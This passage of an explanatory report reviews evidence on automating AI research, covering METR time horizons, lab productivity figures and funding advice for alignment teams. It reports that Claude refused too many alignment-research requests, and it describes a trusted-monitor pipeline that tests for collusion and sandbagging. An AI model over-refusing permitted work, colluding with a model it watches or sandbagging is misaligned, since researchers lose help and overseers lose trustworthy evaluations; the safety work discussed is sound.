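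The intervals are wide mainly because METR has few long tasks. Its suite has about 230 tasks, and none takes a person more than 30 hours. Small changes in the selection therefore have large effects. If METR leaves out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to about 7. The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that one person's time on a task is usually within a factor of three of the true length.

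The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in human completion times throughout the analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

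Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of task length, so extrapolating from a 12-hour horizon should be more reliable than extrapolating from a horizon under 30 minutes.

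METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and a program can score the results, so they resemble specified execution quite closely. Outside software, METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The human times come from people new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day. A researcher who already knows the codebase might do a "12-hour" task in far less time.

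*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November 2026, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker where the work needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

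Africa's scheme puts designing an evaluation and running one in different categories, and METR's result supports that distinction.

### What the labs report

In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May. Before early 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic also concluded that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but still had large gaps in choosing goals.

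In one of its tests, Claude is given a program that trains a small model and has to make it run as fast as possible while producing the same result. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. This is performance engineering, the task Owen's participants were unsure about. It has a fixed goal and a quick automatic check, which seem to have mattered more than the expertise it requires.

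Anthropic has also started to measure judgment. It collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A Claude judge that could see how the session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of cases, up from 51% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had made a poor choice, so the 64% doesn't mean that the model has better judgment in general, and the rise between the two models is more informative.

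OpenAI made a stronger claim in September, announcing in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". This is a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, which is close to Africa's definition of specified execution. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

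OpenAI's November figures, in which agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks, make the September claim look less impressive. On those tasks, the length at which agents succeed half the time would be only a few hours. An agent can complete some tasks that take days while failing many shorter ones, so an announcement that it "can carry out" such work leaves open how often it succeeds.

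The November figures also show that people's predictions in 2024 about which tasks would go first were mostly right.

| Task | Expectation in 2024 | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Easier to automate | Claude wrote over 80% of Anthropic's merged code |
| Monitoring training runs | Easier, if reliable enough | OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks, according to Udinmwen |
| Performance engineering | Unclear | Mythos Preview far exceeded a skilled researcher |
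| Analysing results | Harder | This was the weakest step for agents in PaperBenchX |
| Choosing a direction | Harder | People still do it at both companies |

These figures cover whole companies or research departments. There is less evidence about alignment teams, and much of it is second-hand. Africa heard that one group at Anthropic was spending millions more on computing for safety research, and that two safety organisations, LASR and FAR, had early schemes for automating their projects. Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute had found that Claude refused too many requests for help with alignment research. Such refusals may be a bigger problem in alignment than elsewhere, because researchers who study deception or jailbreaks have to ask for examples of them.

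### More output, smaller gains

How much AI appears to help depends heavily on the measure. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March, it asked 130 research staff to compare their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about 4 times as much, which Anthropic suspects is also too high.

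METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed employees and reviewed internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the company's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

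If the rate rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would have been 1.2, so AI would have made progress about $2/1.2 \approx 1.7$ times as fast. At one company, the estimated multiple therefore falls from 8 for lines of code to 4 for what staff think they produce, and to about 1.7 for progress in the models. These estimates cover different people and periods, so the exact ratios between them mean little, but the drop from output to results is large.

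Outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR notes that much of it could be interpreted in several ways. When METR included other developers' models in the analysis, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4.

In its September account, OpenAI similarly says that its researchers are contributing code faster and running more experiments, but that it doesn't expect overall progress to speed up as much, because AI research has many potential bottlenecks.

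Part of the explanation is that agents speed up only some of a job. If a share $s$ of the work becomes $k$ times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

Suppose an alignment researcher spends half their time on specified tasks, and agents make those tasks 10 times as fast. The researcher then works 1.8 times as fast overall, and even instant agents couldn't raise this above 2. If specified tasks take up 95% of the time, the same agents make the researcher 6.9 times as fast, and the limit is 20. Time spent reviewing the agents' work counts as part of the work that isn't sped up.

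Anthropic leans towards the second picture and suggests that setting direction is only a single-digit percentage of the work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises METR's finding that nothing at Anthropic yet seems to stop the acceleration. However, METR measured well-specified tasks, and Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI cautioned that other work may not have sped up as much.

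### Which way forecasters have erred

Most of Owen's participants seem to have underestimated automation. Only two of the eight thought that agents would write code and run experiments by themselves by 2029, but by June 2026 Anthropic considered Claude as good as skilled people at well-specified experiments. The participant who put the upper limit at a gain of 20–50% was probably too cautious, even if Anthropic staff's estimate of a fourfold gain is too high.

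Cotra judged their January 2026 forecast of time horizons much too conservative less than two months after making it. The forecast, dated 14 January, had a median of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year and a 20th percentile of about 15 hours. The longest measured horizon was then about 5 hours. Opus 4.6 raised it to about 12 hours within weeks, and Mythos Preview passed the forecast's 20th percentile in May.

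These errors don't justify moving every forecast earlier, because they mostly concern coding and other software tasks, where a program can check the result. Anthropic's figures also show that output can rise much faster than the models improve. Theory advanced much faster than Africa expected, but METR's November results are consistent with Africa's prediction that AI wouldn't replace human judgment about formalizations within 18 months.

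Whether the main forecast is coming true depends on what "near-fully automated" means. If it means that agents write most of the code and run most of the experiments, Anthropic was close by the middle of 2026, and other well-funded teams could be too. If it means that a researcher can hand over a specification and rely on the result, agents were still some way from that in November. They failed at more than half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks and at most of the papers in PaperBenchX. The forecast period has three months left, and the large rise in First Proof scores took more than twice that long.

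### What to hire for and fund

Africa concluded that the field should stop funding implementation capacity and that his own team should basically not hire for it. He recommended instead funding senior researchers who are good at choosing directions, and tools that let them use agents well. He argued that when execution requires few resources, choosing well what to execute becomes more valuable. However, he had low confidence in his advice to hire many of these senior researchers. He would still fund open-ended technical work and formalization.

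Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research started from the same expectation in an earlier post, *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, but emphasized building. The post distinguishes pipeline automation, in which agents carry out a procedure that people have designed, from research automation, in which agents also supply the ideas. Hobbhahn thought AI was already good enough for many pipelines, though probably not for research automation.

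Hobbhahn's main example is a pipeline for trusted monitors, models that developers have reason to trust and use to watch other models. Before a new model arrives, a team prepares

- tests of whether it would collude with the model it watches;
- a way to detect sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test;
- tests for serious misalignment;
- a procedure for automated red teaming or for building better monitoring environments.

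When the model arrives, the team runs the tests and, if the model passes, connects it to the prepared procedures, so safety work benefits right away. Without the preparation, the team would spend the first months building infrastructure while others used the model to develop its successor. Hobbhahn expects later AI systems to make most of this engineering obsolete, but thinks a lead of even a few months is worth the effort.

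The two proposals overlap a good deal. Africa also wants research infrastructure built now, and Hobbhahn suggests that some researchers spend much of their time writing well-scoped proposals for agents to carry out later. They differ most over the engineers who would build the pipelines. Hobbhahn's plan needs them now, but a funder who took Africa's summary literally might turn them down. Africa's fuller advice makes an exception for people who build tools or are unusually good at directing agents.

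Hobbhahn may have been too hopeful about evaluations. He thought building them was a narrower and more formal skill than AI research in general, so specialised agents might produce millions of good ones fairly early. METR found that none of the AI-designed evaluations was useful, which counts against the later stages of that plan but not the early ones, in which people decide what threat to test for and agents build the environments.

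Africa's own note attributes two views to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that appear to conflict. One is that alignment has a key shortage of "smart executors", people who can carry out a project well without much direction. The other is that the main bottleneck is a lack of taste about what to pursue. Both can be true if the people in short supply are those who notice, halfway through an experiment, that it no longer tests what it was meant to test. An agent that follows its specification is a poor substitute for people with that skill.

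Execution also still costs money. Udinmwen reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents. Few alignment nonprofits could pay that for long, so a funder who stops paying for implementers may have to pay instead for computing and for somebody qualified to check the results. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. Implementers are among the people best placed to review that code, which is a reason to retrain them before cutting their posts.
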